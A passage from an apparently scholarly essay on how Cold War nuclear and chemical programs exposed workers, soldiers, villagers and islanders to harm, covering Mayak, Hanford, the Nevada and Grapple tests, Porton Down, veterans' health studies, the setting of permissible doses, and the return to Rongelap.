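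Some workers might well have accepted the risk in return for high pay, but they could not judge whether the pay was enough without knowing their doses. The argument that pay compensated for the risk does not apply at all to prisoners, conscripts or villagers.

Mayak also moved people between jobs. From 1954 it let some employees receive up to 1 sievert if it then gave them work without radiation. Others got six months of such work after receiving 0.45 sieverts in a year. These rules protect people from acute illness but not necessarily from cancer. If a repair job delivers 1 sievert in all, one worker can take the whole dose or four can take 0.25 sieverts each. Under the linear no-threshold model, the expected number of cancers is the same. But with four workers it is harder to connect any one cancer to the job, and probably nobody will try if the workers are conscripts who then go home.

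Among the permanent staff whom the plant tested, women had an average plutonium dose to the liver of 0.40 gray, nearly twice the men's average of 0.21. Women's gamma doses were slightly lower than men's. These figures suggest that women did more of the work with plutonium dust, although the plant tested only about a quarter of its staff.

Living in Ozersk, the favored town, did not protect children from Mayak's releases. *Representative Doses to Members of the Public from Atmospheric Releases of 131I* (Eslinger, Napier and Anspaugh, 2014) estimates that the plant released about a million curies of iodine-131 from 1948 to 1972. The estimated thyroid dose for a child born in Ozersk in 1947 is 2.3 gray, with a range of 0.5 to 7.3, several times the estimate for the girl in St. George. The plant's staff were raising families in the town, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb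 project, also worked at the plant. A shared danger can raise θ only if the decision-makers recognize it and think they can reduce it without too much harm to the program.

### Cancer among Mayak's workers and neighbors

Researchers usually express the results as excess relative risk per gray, the fraction by which each gray raises a person's cancer rate. A value of 0.16 means 16 percent more cancer at 1 gray. The main estimates are:

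| Group and cancer | Type of radiation | Excess relative risk per gray | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak workers, deaths from solid cancers except lung, liver and bone | Gamma | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
| Mayak workers, lung cancer deaths | Gamma | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.31 |
| Male Mayak workers, lung cancer deaths at age 60 | Plutonium | 3.5 | 1.5 to 8.9 |
| Female Mayak workers, lung cancer deaths at age 60 | Plutonium | 8.9 | 2.7 to 28 |
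| Techa villagers, new solid cancers | Mixed | 0.77 | 0.13 to 1.5 |

The first row comes from Sokolnikov and colleagues, who followed the workers to 2008 and compared death rates at different doses, adjusting for age, sex and smoking. The lung cancer figures come from *Lung Cancer in the Mayak Workers Cohort* (Stram and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of 930 deaths. Plutonium clearly poses a risk, but the size of that risk is uncertain. The table's ranges for plutonium allow for errors in the dose estimates, and this allowance doubled the upper limit for women.

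Plutonium testing also introduced a bias. *30 Years of International Collaboration on Cancer Risk Estimation* (Sokolnikov and Preston, 2024) notes that workers had a high risk of dying of cancer within two years of their first test. Doctors had apparently tested some of them because they were already ill. The 2015 analysis therefore counted workers as untested for the two years after their first test.

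The estimated cancer risk per gray of gamma radiation is lower for Mayak workers than for Western nuclear workers. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (2024) cites an estimate of 0.46 per gray for solid cancers other than lung among French, British and American workers. The two estimates cover slightly different lists of cancers, and their ranges overlap. Errors in the early dose records may also affect the comparison, since researchers had to reconstruct at least one year's badge reading for 70 percent of the Mayak workers. The lower risk per gray does not mean that Mayak's workers were safer, because they received much higher doses.

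The workers' study relies on Mayak's personnel files, so it leaves out prisoners and conscripts who never held a job in one of the plants it covers, and who may have done some of the most dangerous work. It has also lost track of 23 percent of its members, mostly people who moved away, whom privacy rules have made hard to trace since 2004.

Researchers had to reconstruct the villagers' doses from contamination measurements and residents' histories. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023) describe the latest reconstruction, which covers the river and the 1957 accident, in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*. The evidence is strongest for leukemia. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* cites an analysis that attributed 40 percent of 50 leukemia deaths to radiation. Silkin and Krestinina (2025), in *Radiogenic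 Risk of Lung Cancer Development in the Southern Urals Populations*, found no significant increase in lung cancer with dose. The estimated increase in risk was 0.13 per gray (range −0.56 to 1.07), so the data are compatible with no effect or with a doubling of risk at 1 gray.

The United States helped fund this research from 1994, but ended its support after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl report that scientists on both sides have been completing and publishing what they had (*Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*, 2025).

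### The Hanford thyroid study

Davis and colleagues studied 3,440 people who might have received radioactive iodine from Hanford as children. They estimated each person's thyroid dose, which averaged 0.174 gray, and checked whether thyroid disease was more common at higher doses. According to *Hypothyroidism after radiation exposure*, they found no link between dose and either an underactive thyroid or autoimmune thyroid disease. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* also reports little evidence of extra thyroid cancer.

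The study is good evidence against an epidemic of thyroid disease caused by Hanford, but it does not rule out a small number of extra cancers. It found only 19 thyroid cancers, so a few caused by radioactive iodine could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also had to estimate doses about four decades after the largest releases, and errors in those estimates could have hidden a weak link between dose and disease.

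The thyroid study gives little support to the National Park Service's claim, which it still makes, that the Green Run caused higher cancer rates among Hanford's neighbors. The Green Run accounted for only about 1 percent of the iodine Hanford released. But many neighbors had stopped trusting official findings before the study was complete. In 1994 Tom Bailie, a local farmer, told an ACHRE hearing about a "death mile" where every family had thyroid problems, disabled children or cancer. ACHRE doubted that any federally funded study, however good, could convince people in Bailie's position after four decades of secrecy.

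## Soldiers ordered into weapons tests

Soldiers at the Nevada bomb tests took part under orders, without being asked for their consent. They faced punishment if they refused to climb into a trench, whereas a plant worker at Hanford could at least quit. Armies also bound the men to secrecy, which kept them from comparing illnesses later, and some did not tell their doctors where they had been. Congress lifted the secrecy obligation for American veterans only in 1996. These veterans also could not sue over injuries they suffered in service.

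Commanders had a reason to prevent radiation sickness, since a vomiting soldier cannot fight, but little reason to prevent cancer decades later. ACHRE's *The Bomb Tests* quotes a participant in a 1950 Defense Department meeting who argued that many men sent on atomic missions would not come back anyway, so a cancer 20 years later was "just of no significance to us." That argument is reasonable for soldiers in a nuclear war but poor for those on a peacetime exercise, who were all going home. In the terms of the model, θ was fairly high for acute illness and close to zero for cancer. The American records are consistent with this pattern. More than 200,000 people took part in the tests, and only about 1,200 are known to have received more than 5 rem, today's yearly limit for radiation workers.

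### Desert Rock

From 1951 to 1957, roughly 50,000 troops took part in exercises that the US Army ran at the Nevada test site from a camp called Desert Rock. The Army wanted to learn how to fight on an atomic battlefield and to convince soldiers that they could survive on one. Typically the men heard lectures, watched an explosion from trenches, and moved toward ground zero to look at damaged equipment or attack an imaginary enemy. An official account, *Military On-Site Training and Observation*, counts 18 explosions used for maneuvers or observation by the spring of 1955. Marines and soldiers practiced helicopter assaults at two more explosions in 1957, Hood and Smoky, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

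At the first exercise, the troops stayed seven miles from the blast, the minimum distance the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set for its own staff. In 1952 the Defense Department asked to move them to about four miles away. Shields Warren, who ran the AEC's biology and medicine division, objected on safety grounds, but the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, let the exercise go ahead. The next year the military took over responsibility for the troops' safety and allowed them twice the radiation dose that the AEC allowed its workers.

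Few of the men had their own film badges. ACHRE found that only 2,282 of the 17,062 participants in the 1953 series are known to have had one. Maneuver units got one badge per platoon, and observers got one per bus. A shared badge gives a fair estimate of the dose for men who stay together, but not for a man who wanders into a patch of fallout.

In 1953, a few officers volunteered to crouch much closer to the blast than the other troops, after calculating a safe distance for themselves. They had agreed to a limit of 10 roentgens (a roentgen of gamma rays gives a person about 1 rem). Their badges averaged 14 roentgens, and a later memo put the true dose, including neutrons, at about 24 rem. The officers underestimated the risk even though they knew far more about it than the enlisted men behind them.

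Military doctors sometimes rejected risky proposals. In 1952 the Navy considered spraying ships with radioactive material to make training more realistic, but its medical bureau turned the idea down because sailors might take the material into their bodies.

### Totskoye and Reggane

The largest known exercise took place near Totskoye, in the southern Urals, on 14 September 1954. A Soviet bomber dropped a 40-kiloton bomb, and about 45,000 troops under Marshal Georgy Zhukov then fought a mock battle around the site. Some units passed within several hundred meters of ground zero that day. Survey teams measured radiation on the ground, but most of the men had no individual dose record. The troops had to promise to keep silent for 25 years. No long-term health study comparable to the American and British ones has appeared.

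France held a much smaller exercise at Reggane on 25 April 1961, apparently with about 200 men, after a test of less than a kiloton. An armored patrol drove to within about 300 meters of ground zero, and infantry dug in several hundred meters away. According to a confidential military history that reached the French press in 2010, one aim was to study the weapon's physical and psychological effects on men. The history concluded that a soldier 800 meters from such an explosion, and outside the fallout, would still be fit to fight.

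### Operation Grapple

Britain held the Grapple tests in 1957 and 1958 to develop a hydrogen bomb. The servicemen at Malden and Christmas Islands built runways, crewed ships, cooked, and flew aircraft through the clouds to collect samples. Most only watched the explosions, with their backs turned and eyes covered for the flash. The task force had about 4,500 people in mid-1958. Over the whole operation, 551 New Zealand sailors and nearly 300 Fijian servicemen also took part.

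The rules at the earlier tests in Australia had required everyone to wear a radiation badge. The *Nuclear Test Veterans Records Exercise Phase 1 Report*, by AWE, the company that now builds Britain's warheads, explains that Grapple dropped this requirement because most badges had shown no measurable dose. From January 1957, only people who might enter contaminated areas received badges, and fixed instruments monitored the rest of Christmas Island.

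In 1958 Britain planned to explode two bombs from balloons over the island itself. The task force commander, John Grandy, reconsidered whether to issue radiation badges to everyone there, partly because disability claims might be hard to disprove without them. But he decided that a general issue "may provoke anxiety," particularly among the Gilbertese plantation workers. That summer a British army engineer who had served at Grapple without a badge died of leukemia. A pensions tribunal ruled in 1961 that he had not been exposed to radiation at the test. The ruling may well have been correct, since most badges on the island would probably have read zero. But badge readings would have been valuable evidence in later disputes, for the government if they were zero and for the veterans if they were not.

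### Training or experiment

Most of the Americans at the tests were not research subjects, although veterans often describe themselves as guinea pigs. ACHRE identified six activities there that would now count as research on human subjects, involving no more than 3,000 people. Officials at the time treated only two of them as human research: the placement of volunteer officers close to the detonations and a study of temporary blindness from the flash. Most of the research subjects faced no more danger than other participants, but several hundred may have.

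The research mainly examined whether soldiers could keep their nerve. Popular Science's *Operation Plumbbob and the Psychology of a Nuclear Blast* reports that psychologists brought 167 paratroopers to a 1957 nuclear test called Galileo and tested 100 of them after the explosion on tasks such as taking apart and reassembling a rifle.

In 1956, Britain also sent an "indoctrinee force" of British, Australian and New Zealand officers to Maralinga to experience a nuclear explosion and inspect its effects. Some of them then walked and crawled through contaminated ground in different kinds of clothing. The Ministry of Defence has maintained that this was a test of the clothing, but the officers wearing it bore the risk if it failed to protect them.

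From February 1953, a secret Defense Department policy required written consent from subjects of research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. Maneuvers were called training, so the soldiers on them had no such protection, even where the danger was the same.

### Gas chambers and nerve agents

In the chemical programs, the men were clearly the subjects. About 60,000 American servicemen took part in tests of mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent, during the Second World War. Most received a drop or a patch on the skin. At least 4,000 had heavier exposures, in gas chambers or on contaminated ground, according to a 1993 Institute of Medicine review. At the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, sailors in masks and treated clothing sat in a chamber filled with mustard vapor, and returned on later days until their skin reddened. Researchers used the burn as evidence that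 the clothing had failed.

The historian Susan Smith has documented mustard gas tests that exposed Black, Japanese American and Puerto Rican soldiers, with white soldiers as the comparison group, to find out whether darker skin resisted the gas better. Officers threatened participants with prison if they talked about the tests. A 1993 review linked mustard exposure to lung and skin cancers and to chronic lung disease, but many of the men had never told a doctor they had been exposed. The Department of Veterans Affairs promised to find 4,000 of the test subjects but had contacted only 610 by 2015.

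Britain ran its trials at Porton Down, a military laboratory in southern England. On 6 May 1953, scientists there dripped 200 milligrams of the nerve agent sarin onto cloth on the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, to learn how much would get through clothing. Maddison died that day. Less than two weeks earlier, another man had fallen into a coma after 300 milligrams, and the scientists had lowered the dose and continued. Maddison had volunteered for a little money and some leave, but some Porton volunteers believed they were helping with research on the common cold. A secret inquest in 1953 recorded death by misadventure, but a second inquest in 2004 found that Maddison had been unlawfully killed.

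*Sarin exposure, mortality and cancer incidence in UK military veterans* (Archer, Keegan and colleagues, 2024) identified 2,975 men exposed to sarin at Porton. The team's broader study, *Mortality and cancer incidence in UK military veterans involved in human experiments* (2023), compared 18,133 men who took part in trials there between 1941 and 1989 with 17,591 similar veterans who did not. Over about 48 years, the Porton men's death rate was 6 percent higher than that of the other veterans, but their cancer rate was no higher. For men who attended between 1960 and 1964, the death rate was 34 percent higher. The researchers could not trace this excess to one chemical because many men had received several. Alcohol-related deaths were 44 percent higher among the Porton men, which suggests that the groups differed in more than their exposure to chemicals.

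### What happened to the atomic veterans' health

The first health concerns arose from the Smoky nuclear test. In 1980 the US Centers for Disease Control reported nine leukemias among the men at the test. It later reported a tenth, and larger studies followed.

| Group | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,224 participants at Smoky, 1957 | National rates | 10 leukemias, 4 expected; 112 cancers of all kinds, 117.5 expected |
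| 8,554 US Navy veterans of Pacific tests in 1958 | Navy veterans not at tests | Death rate 10 percent higher; 66 deaths from digestive cancers, 44.9 expected |
| 114,270 US veterans of eight test series | National rates, and each other by dose | No increase in leukemia with dose |
| 21,357 British participants | 22,312 similar men not at tests | Death rate about 2 percent higher; most types of leukemia more than a third higher |
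| 954 Canadian participants | Matched men | No difference, but only a very large one would have shown |

These results rule out a large epidemic of cancer among the veterans as a whole, but not harm to the most exposed. The doses measured at Smoky were too low to explain its leukemias, so either the cluster was chance or the measurements missed something. In the 1958 Navy group, the 1,094 men with more than 1 rem had 42 percent more cancer deaths than expected, but cancer deaths did not clearly rise with dose. The British leukemia result is harder to dismiss because leukemia is the cancer whose risk radiation raises most, but few of the British men have a recorded dose to test it against.

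Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. ACHRE took 220,000 American participants with an average dose of 0.6 rem and a risk of 8 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem (one person-rem is 1 rem to one person). That gives

220,000 × 0.6 × 8/10,000 ≈ 106 extra deaths,

among about 48,000 cancer deaths expected anyway. Chance alone could easily move a total of that size by 200 in either direction, so even a perfect study could not find the 106.

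The records are flawed. A 1985 National Academy of Sciences study of 46,186 American participants turned out to include 4,500 men who had never attended a test and omit 15,000 who had. In the British cohort, only 8 percent of the men have a recorded dose above zero, averaging 9.9 millisieverts (about 1 rem), according to *Ionizing radiation exposure during adulthood and risk of developing central nervous system*, a review of brain tumor studies.

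Armies also recruit healthy men, who go on to die at lower rates than the public, so comparing veterans with the public can hide harm from the tests. *Risk of Developing Non-Cancerous Central Nervous System Diseases Due to Ionizing Radiation* reports that deaths from nervous-system diseases among the 114,270 Americans were 16 percent below the national rate. Comparing veterans with other veterans avoids much of this problem but can create another. An early British study found 28 cases of leukemia and multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, in test participants and 6 in the comparison group. The participants' rates were only slightly above the national average, while the comparison group's were unusually low. *Asbestos-related cancer in naval personnel* points out that sailors had also worked with asbestos, which itself causes cancer.

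### Damage in the chromosomes

When radiation badges are missing, chromosomes can provide evidence of exposure. Radiation can break them, and the cell sometimes joins the wrong pieces. These exchanges, called translocations, can persist in the blood for decades. In 2008 researchers at Massey University in New Zealand compared 49 sailors who had served at Grapple with 50 similar men. The sailors had about 29 translocations per 1,000 cells, compared with about 10 in the comparison group.

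By contrast, *Effects of Nuclear Test Participation on UK Veterans and Families* (Anderson, 2026) reports no significant difference between 48 British test veterans and 38 others in any type of chromosome damage. The researchers had sought men who were more likely to have been exposed, which should have made an effect easier to find. But they recruited men still alive some 60 years after the tests, and had to exclude anyone who had received chemotherapy or radiotherapy, since both damage chromosomes. That would have removed many of the men who had developed cancer.

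Both studies may be right about the men they tested. In the British study, five Maralinga veterans with more hazardous jobs had 0.80 complex rearrangements per 100 cells, compared with 0.30 for the test veterans overall. Four men who had served on ships also had a raised average. Three of them came from HMS Diana, which the Navy had sent through fallout in 1956. Complex rearrangements can be a sign of inhaled plutonium, but groups of four and five are too small to support a firm conclusion.

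Anderson and colleagues also sequenced the DNA of 60 families, half of them veterans' families, and found no overall increase in new mutations in the children. A fifth of the test veterans reported a child or grandchild with a congenital abnormality, a higher share than in the comparison group, but families with such worries were probably more likely to join the study. The worry itself does harm. Of 89 test veterans, 34 percent had clinically significant anxiety, more than twice the usual rate in older men.

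### The missing blood tests

British veterans have long believed that the government took blood and urine samples to study what the bombs did to them, then hid the results. In 2018 the defense minister Tobias Ellwood told Parliament that the ministry could find no information about such tests. In May 2024 another minister, Andrew Murrison, published 151 records found by searching a government database called Merlin for "blood" and "urine" (Murrison, 2024). According to *Veterans* (Sandher-Jones, 2026), the ministry had moved more than 19,300 Merlin records to the National Archives by April 2026.

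The results of the ministry's own search, published in July 2026, show that officials required blood counts for most men going to Australia, but initially not for most of those going to Christmas Island. The Army Historical Branch's *Blood and Urine Monitoring Arrangements for British Army Participants in Nuclear Tests* examined 350 soldiers' files and scaled up the results to about 7,000 men. It estimated that 2,362 should have had a count before leaving and that about 1,012 did. For the others, either nobody did the test or the record is gone. Officials had probably removed 484 men's medical records to deal with their pension claims and never put them back, so a veteran who claimed a pension could lose the file he needed to support his claim.

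AWE found very few references to blood tests after exposure and no general policy of urine testing. This is evidence against a large secret experiment, because experimenters would have wanted samples taken afterward. In letters from 1958, RAF doctors called blood counts useless for detecting small doses. Roy Pilgrim, of the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment, accepted the medical point but still wanted counts for everyone, to keep men with early signs of blood disease out of the force. Apart from safety, which Pilgrim thought adequate, the "main concern" was to avoid claims, legal battles and bad publicity.

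If the RAF doctors were right, as later science suggests, most veterans could not learn from the lost counts whether radiation made them ill. The counts still matter for deciding whether the government misled people. LABRATS, a veterans' campaign group, took the July reports as confirmation that officials had lost or destroyed records or had never done the tests. In August the ministry admitted that scientists at Porton Down had collected up to 50,000 paper files, including test veterans' medical records, which its two-year review had not examined (Boniface 2026, *Nuclear test veterans' medical records were gathered by secret government lab*). In September Ellwood said that some of what he had told Parliament, based on ministry briefings, was "a complete lie" (Wilson 2026, *Ministry of Defence withheld information about nuclear test veterans' records, ex-minister claims*). The ministry replied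 that it had searched extensively and published its findings in full.

An independent panel under Bishop James Jones will conduct the inquiry that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, authorized in November, with an interim report due by October 2027. In *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans* (2026), Burnham told Parliament that many young servicemen had witnessed tests without their knowledge or consent. He also stated as fact that the veterans had cancer rates far above the general population's and had passed illness on to their descendants. The British cohort and family studies do not support either health claim.

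## How permissible doses were set for other people

Authorities set a permissible dose, the most radiation a given group was allowed to receive, for the plant workers, the soldiers in the trenches and the families downwind of Nevada. A limit protects people when it stops an operation that would exceed it. But officials can also treat any dose below the limit as acceptable and stop asking whether a cheap precaution would reduce it. In the model above, a decision-maker who does this gives no weight to harm below the limit.

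### From tolerance dose to permissible dose

The first limits came from people who worked with X-rays and wanted to avoid injuring themselves. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller estimated the exposure of operators who seemed healthy at several well-run X-ray installations. He proposed a "tolerance dose" of a hundredth of the amount that reddens the skin, spread over a month. The idea depended on there being a threshold below which the body suffers no lasting harm. In 1934 an American committee of X-ray and radium specialists set the tolerance dose at 0.1 roentgen a day.

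Hermann Muller showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments suggested that even small doses cause some, which undermined the idea of a threshold below which radiation was harmless. After the war the American committee became the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP). It replaced the tolerance dose with a "permissible dose," one not expected to cause "appreciable bodily injury" in a person's lifetime, and lowered the limit to 0.3 roentgen a week.

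The term "permissible dose" was more honest than "tolerance dose", since it allowed for some risk. It also changed the question from whether a dose was harmless, which is a matter for scientists, to whether the risk was acceptable. That depends on who benefits and who bears the risk, and radiologists have no special authority to judge it.

The people who set permissible doses had close ties to the weapons program. The NCRP's postwar members came from medical societies, equipment makers and government bodies, including the AEC and the armed services. Gioacchino Failla, the physicist who led its work on external radiation, also chaired the AEC's Advisory Committee on Biology and Medicine, which had no member representing the people downwind. The committee's *Minutes 58th Meeting* (1956) list six members present that November. Two of them, Shields Warren and John Bugher, had previously run the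 AEC division whose proposals they were judging, and a third, Simeon Cantril, had been a doctor at Hanford during the war.

An innocent explanation for much of this is that the bomb program had employed many of the people who understood radiation injury. Outside standards also restrained the AEC to some extent. Failla told the November meeting that the accepted limit for strontium-90 in the body might be too strict, but that the AEC had to use it. He said it would be unwise to propose a change because others might question the AEC's motive.

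The suspicion has lasted. In *A Perspective on Public Concerns about Exposure to Fallout*, Hoffman, Apostoaei and Thomas (2001) report that activists and some scientists believe national advisory committees consist largely of researchers who depend on government money and are reluctant to embarrass their sponsors. They acknowledge that most of their own funding also came from the government.

### Limits by group

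Gordon Dunning, an AEC scientist, compiled a history of the Nevada limits in 1957. The figures below for test staff and the public come from his *Radiological Safety for the Nevada Test Site* and from the advisory committee's minutes. The figures for laboratory workers, set by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), come from Maclellan's *Grappling with the Bomb* (2017), a history of the British hydrogen bomb tests. One roentgen (r) corresponds to about 0.01 sievert.

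| Group | Date | Limit or guide |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory workers | 1956 | 0.3 r a week, or about 15 r a year |
| Laboratory workers | 1958 | 3 r a quarter, averaging 5 r a year |
| Nevada test staff | Early 1951 | 3 r for the test series |
| Nevada test staff | From October 1951 | 3.9 r in any 13 weeks |
| Nevada test staff | 1957 | 3 r in any 13 weeks and 5 r in a year |
| People near the Nevada site | Early 1951 | None stated |
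| People near the Nevada site | 1951–52 | 3 r in 10 weeks |
| People near the Nevada site | 1953 | 3.9 r in 13 weeks |
| People near the Nevada site | From 1954 | 3.9 r in a year |
| People near the Nevada site | Proposed November 1956 | 3.9 r in a year and 10 r in ten years |
| Troops at Nevada | 1953 | 6 r; 10 r for volunteer officers |
| Rongelap islanders | 1957 | No separate limit; about 0.5 r expected from outside the body in the first year |

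The AEC gave the public near the test site almost the same radiation limit as it gave its own staff. In 1951 it applied a limit of 0.3 roentgen a week, the accepted international level for radiation workers. Those workers were adults who knew about the hazard, wore badges and were paid, but the AEC applied the figure to families that included infants. In 1957 the yearly limit for people off the site was still 78 percent of the limit for test staff. By 1958 the NCRP was recommending 0.5 rem a year for members of the public, about an eighth of the yearly off-site limit in Nevada.

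The public's limit also covered only gamma rays from outside the body. A child in St. George could stay below the limit of 3.9 roentgens and still receive about 30 rad to the thyroid from contaminated milk.

Officials adjusted some standards quickly. In May 1951 a planning committee proposed that radioactivity in the air where people lived should not exceed one microcurie per cubic meter, averaged over a day. In July the committee raised the limit to 100. Dunning gives no reason for the increase. It may have mattered less than it seems, because the committee used the limit mainly to estimate doses from outside the body, and officials dropped it in 1954 because they had better methods. But the increase came just before a test series and made testing easier.

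Officials would not necessarily move people when the limit was exceeded. Under the 1957 criteria, the AEC would ask people to stay indoors if the fallout would give about 10 roentgens outdoors over its whole lifetime. It would not evacuate a large community for an expected dose of up to 30 roentgens, after allowing for shelter and the body's own repair. Between 30 and 50, it would evacuate only if leaving would spare people at least 15 roentgens. Evacuation has its own dangers, as Dunning points out, and a hurried one can expose people to more fallout than staying put. These dangers are a good reason to set a high threshold for evacuation once fallout has arrived, but not to fire a shot that might produce it.

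In November 1956 the advisory committee noted that the ICRP, the NCRP and the National Academy of Sciences were all moving toward stricter limits. In response, it proposed the ten-year total, a real tightening. But it called the figures guides rather than limits because, it said, somewhat higher exposures "would not be hazardous." It approved them in view of the need for more weapons tests. Dunning had already assured the members that the weapons group could carry out the necessary tests without exceeding the figures.

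The military wanted a higher dose limit for its soldiers, and in 1953 it set one of 6 roentgens. The AEC's limit for its own staff was 3.9 roentgens by then, up from 3 at the first Nevada series. A higher limit for a single exposure is not absurd, since a soldier might attend only one exercise while a test worker could receive the limit repeatedly. But soldiers had no say in the limit and usually had no badge to show whether the Army had kept to it.

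### A separate standard for "primitive peoples"

In November 1956 Wilfred Oulton, who commanded the task force for Operation Grapple, sent 14 recipients a top-secret paper on the danger area around the planned British tests. Part of it dealt with islanders who might be caught in fallout, perhaps in open boats.

The planners started from a dose and worked out how much fallout would deliver it. They assumed that "civilised populations" wore boots and clothing and washed, while "primitive peoples" did none of this and would therefore reach the same dose with less fallout. They called this lower amount level B′ and wanted the danger area to enclose every place where fallout might reach that level.

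The quoted passage sets the same dose for islanders and British personnel, and the insulting assumption led to a stricter contamination limit for the islanders. Maclellan instead reads it as permitting islanders a higher dose. The problem was the size of the dose, since the planners themselves estimated that an islander at level B′ would receive about 15 times what the ICRP would permit.

A week later officials agreed that exposures would "necessarily" exceed the ICRP's levels. They decided to tell the minister that independent authorities expected only a very slight hazard to health, "and that only to primitive peoples."

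The planners expected the bombs to burst high in the air, which produces little local fallout, but they drew the danger area for an accidental surface burst. It was considerably larger than the areas for similar American tests. However, the original boundary was a circle of 400 nautical miles, and officials who thought it "patently too large" redrew it with straight sides that left out inhabited islands, including Fanning and Washington. The planners had also based the circle on a surface burst of 150 kilotons, and the largest Grapple bomb, in April 1958, exploded with nearly 20 times that force.

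### The return to Rongelap

The people of Rongelap left their atoll after fallout from the Castle Bravo test in 1954. Dunning (1957) reports in *Radioactive Contamination of Certain Areas in the Pacific Ocean from Nuclear Tests* that the 154 people of Utirik, which was less contaminated, went home that June.

At a closed meeting of the AEC's advisory committee on 13 and 14 January 1956, Merril Eisenbud described plans to measure how much radioactivity people took in when they lived in a contaminated place. He said such data had never been available, and that while the islanders did not live as Westerners did, they were "more like us than the mice." Eisenbud was speaking about Utirik, since the Rongelap people were still in exile, but writers often connect the remark with Rongelap.

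At the same meeting, Eisenbud argued that the AEC should pay enough for uranium to cover ventilation in the mines. He was among the strongest advocates for the miners, although he also made the most notorious remark about the Marshallese. He may have treated the two groups differently because he thought the miners were in danger and the people of Utirik were not.

The advisory committee approved the return to Rongelap that November. Its minutes record that the islanders' morale was low and that going home would benefit them. Bentley Glass, a geneticist, thought this benefit outweighed the danger and considered it unrealistic to apply dose levels meant for a large population to so small a group. The members also agreed that, because the islanders had already received so much radiation, limiting their exposure from then on was "unrealistic."

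That last argument is hard to defend. Earlier in the same meeting, the members had discussed the legal and psychological problems of taking workers off the job once they reached a recommended maximum of 50 roentgens in ten years. A large past dose was a reason to protect those workers from more radiation, yet the argument used it to justify not limiting the exposure of islanders who had received 175 roentgens in about two days. The argument also did not apply to about 100 of the roughly 180 people living on Rongelap by March 1958, who had not been there or on neighboring Ailinginae when the fallout came down.

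The committee recognized that letting the islanders receive more radiation than Americans could attract criticism. It also warned that if further tests forced a second evacuation, world opinion might turn against testing.

The islanders went home in mid-1957. *Return of Rongelapese*, a chapter of Dunning's report on the Pacific, predicts a gamma dose of no more than about 0.5 roentgen in the first year. The average reading on Rongelap Island that June was consistent with this, at 0.03 milliroentgen an hour, or 0.26 roentgen over a year spent outdoors. For strontium-90, the AEC relied on advice from the National Academy of Sciences that a tenth of the burden permitted for adult workers was acceptable for everyone.

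The weak point in the AEC's assessment was its inadequate treatment of the internal dose from food. Cesium and strontium pass from soil into plants and then into people. The islanders' intake of these elements also interested the researchers. Robert Conard, the Brookhaven National Laboratory doctor who led the medical surveys, wrote with colleagues that life on the island would provide "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings."

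Whether the return was itself an experiment is disputed. Newsday reports that a tribunal ruled in 2007 that the Brookhaven doctors had returned the islanders to an atoll they knew was highly contaminated, had not adequately warned them about local food, and had used the return to study how radioactive material moves through the body. The ACHRE panel concluded, in the *Introduction* to its findings on the miners and the Marshallese, that nobody had exposed the islanders in order to study them and that the monitoring was part of their medical care. But it also found that until well into the 1960s doctors did not properly explain the hazards or the difference between treatment and research.

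On the question of motives, the November minutes fit ACHRE's account better, since they show the islanders' low morale and the benefits of going home being weighed against the possible radiation hazard. Still, officials who hoped to learn from people living on the atoll had an interest in finding it habitable. The residents left again in 1985.

### Small risks and large populations

The linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk is proportional to dose, gives a simple formula:

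expected deaths = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose.

The ICRP's current figure for the last term is about 5 percent per sievert. It comes mainly from studies of the Japanese bomb survivors, and the ICRP roughly halves the risk seen at high doses to allow for a weaker effect when doses are low or spread over time. The table applies this figure to four cases, with doses in millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert). The last two doses are hypothetical.

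| Group | People | Dose to each | Added risk to each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap, predicted external dose for the first year | 180 | 5 mSv | 1 in 4,000 | 0.05 |
| St. George, if everyone received the yearly limit | 4,500 | 39 mSv | 1 in 510 | 9 |
| United States in the 1950s | 160 million | 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 | 8,000 |
| The world in 1957 | 2.8 billion | 0.1 mSv | 1 in 200,000 | 14,000 |

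An American in the third row would be sensible to ignore a risk of 1 in 20,000, because about one person in five dies of cancer anyway. Yet the same dose would kill 8,000 people across the population. In March 1957 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons that the hazards of fallout from testing were "negligible." That could be true of the risk to almost any listener even if fallout killed thousands of people. The total number of deaths is the relevant figure for a government deciding whether to hold a test, because the government is imposing the risk on everyone at once.

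British officials were privately uneasy about their public promise that no test would take place if radioactive material might affect inhabited islands. In March 1957 one government office objected that the tests would add some strontium-90 to people's bones. The Foreign Office replied that the promise meant there would be no harmful effect, but an official there said in a letter Maclellan quotes that they were trying not to use the phrase too often.

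Totals alone can be just as misleading. At the predicted external dose, Rongelap's expected deaths are close to zero because so few people lived there, but each of them faced five times the risk of the American in the table. Glass's argument about small populations makes sense if the aim is to limit total harm, but by the same reasoning, testing near a few islanders would be better than testing near a city. Small groups therefore also need a limit on the risk to each person.

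National averages also understate the risk to children who drank more milk than most. Hoffman and colleagues point out that for those born at the start of 1952, the estimated average thyroid dose from Nevada's iodine exceeded 0.3 gray in 236 counties and was between 0.1 and 0.3 gray in another 1,912.

### The dispute over low doses

Nobody could directly observe the 8,000 deaths in the hypothetical American case. Extra deaths grow in proportion to the number of people studied, while the random variation in ordinary cancer deaths grows with the square root of that number. Suppose a fifth of people die of cancer anyway, and the extra deaths must be at least twice the typical random variation to stand out. A study then needs about 320 people at 1 sievert, 32,000 at 0.1 sievert and 3.2 million at 0.01 sievert, a hundredfold increase for each tenfold reduction in dose. At 1 millisievert, it would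 need more people than lived in the United States in the 1950s. Real studies need even more, because smoking, diet and errors in the dose estimates make the extra deaths harder to detect.

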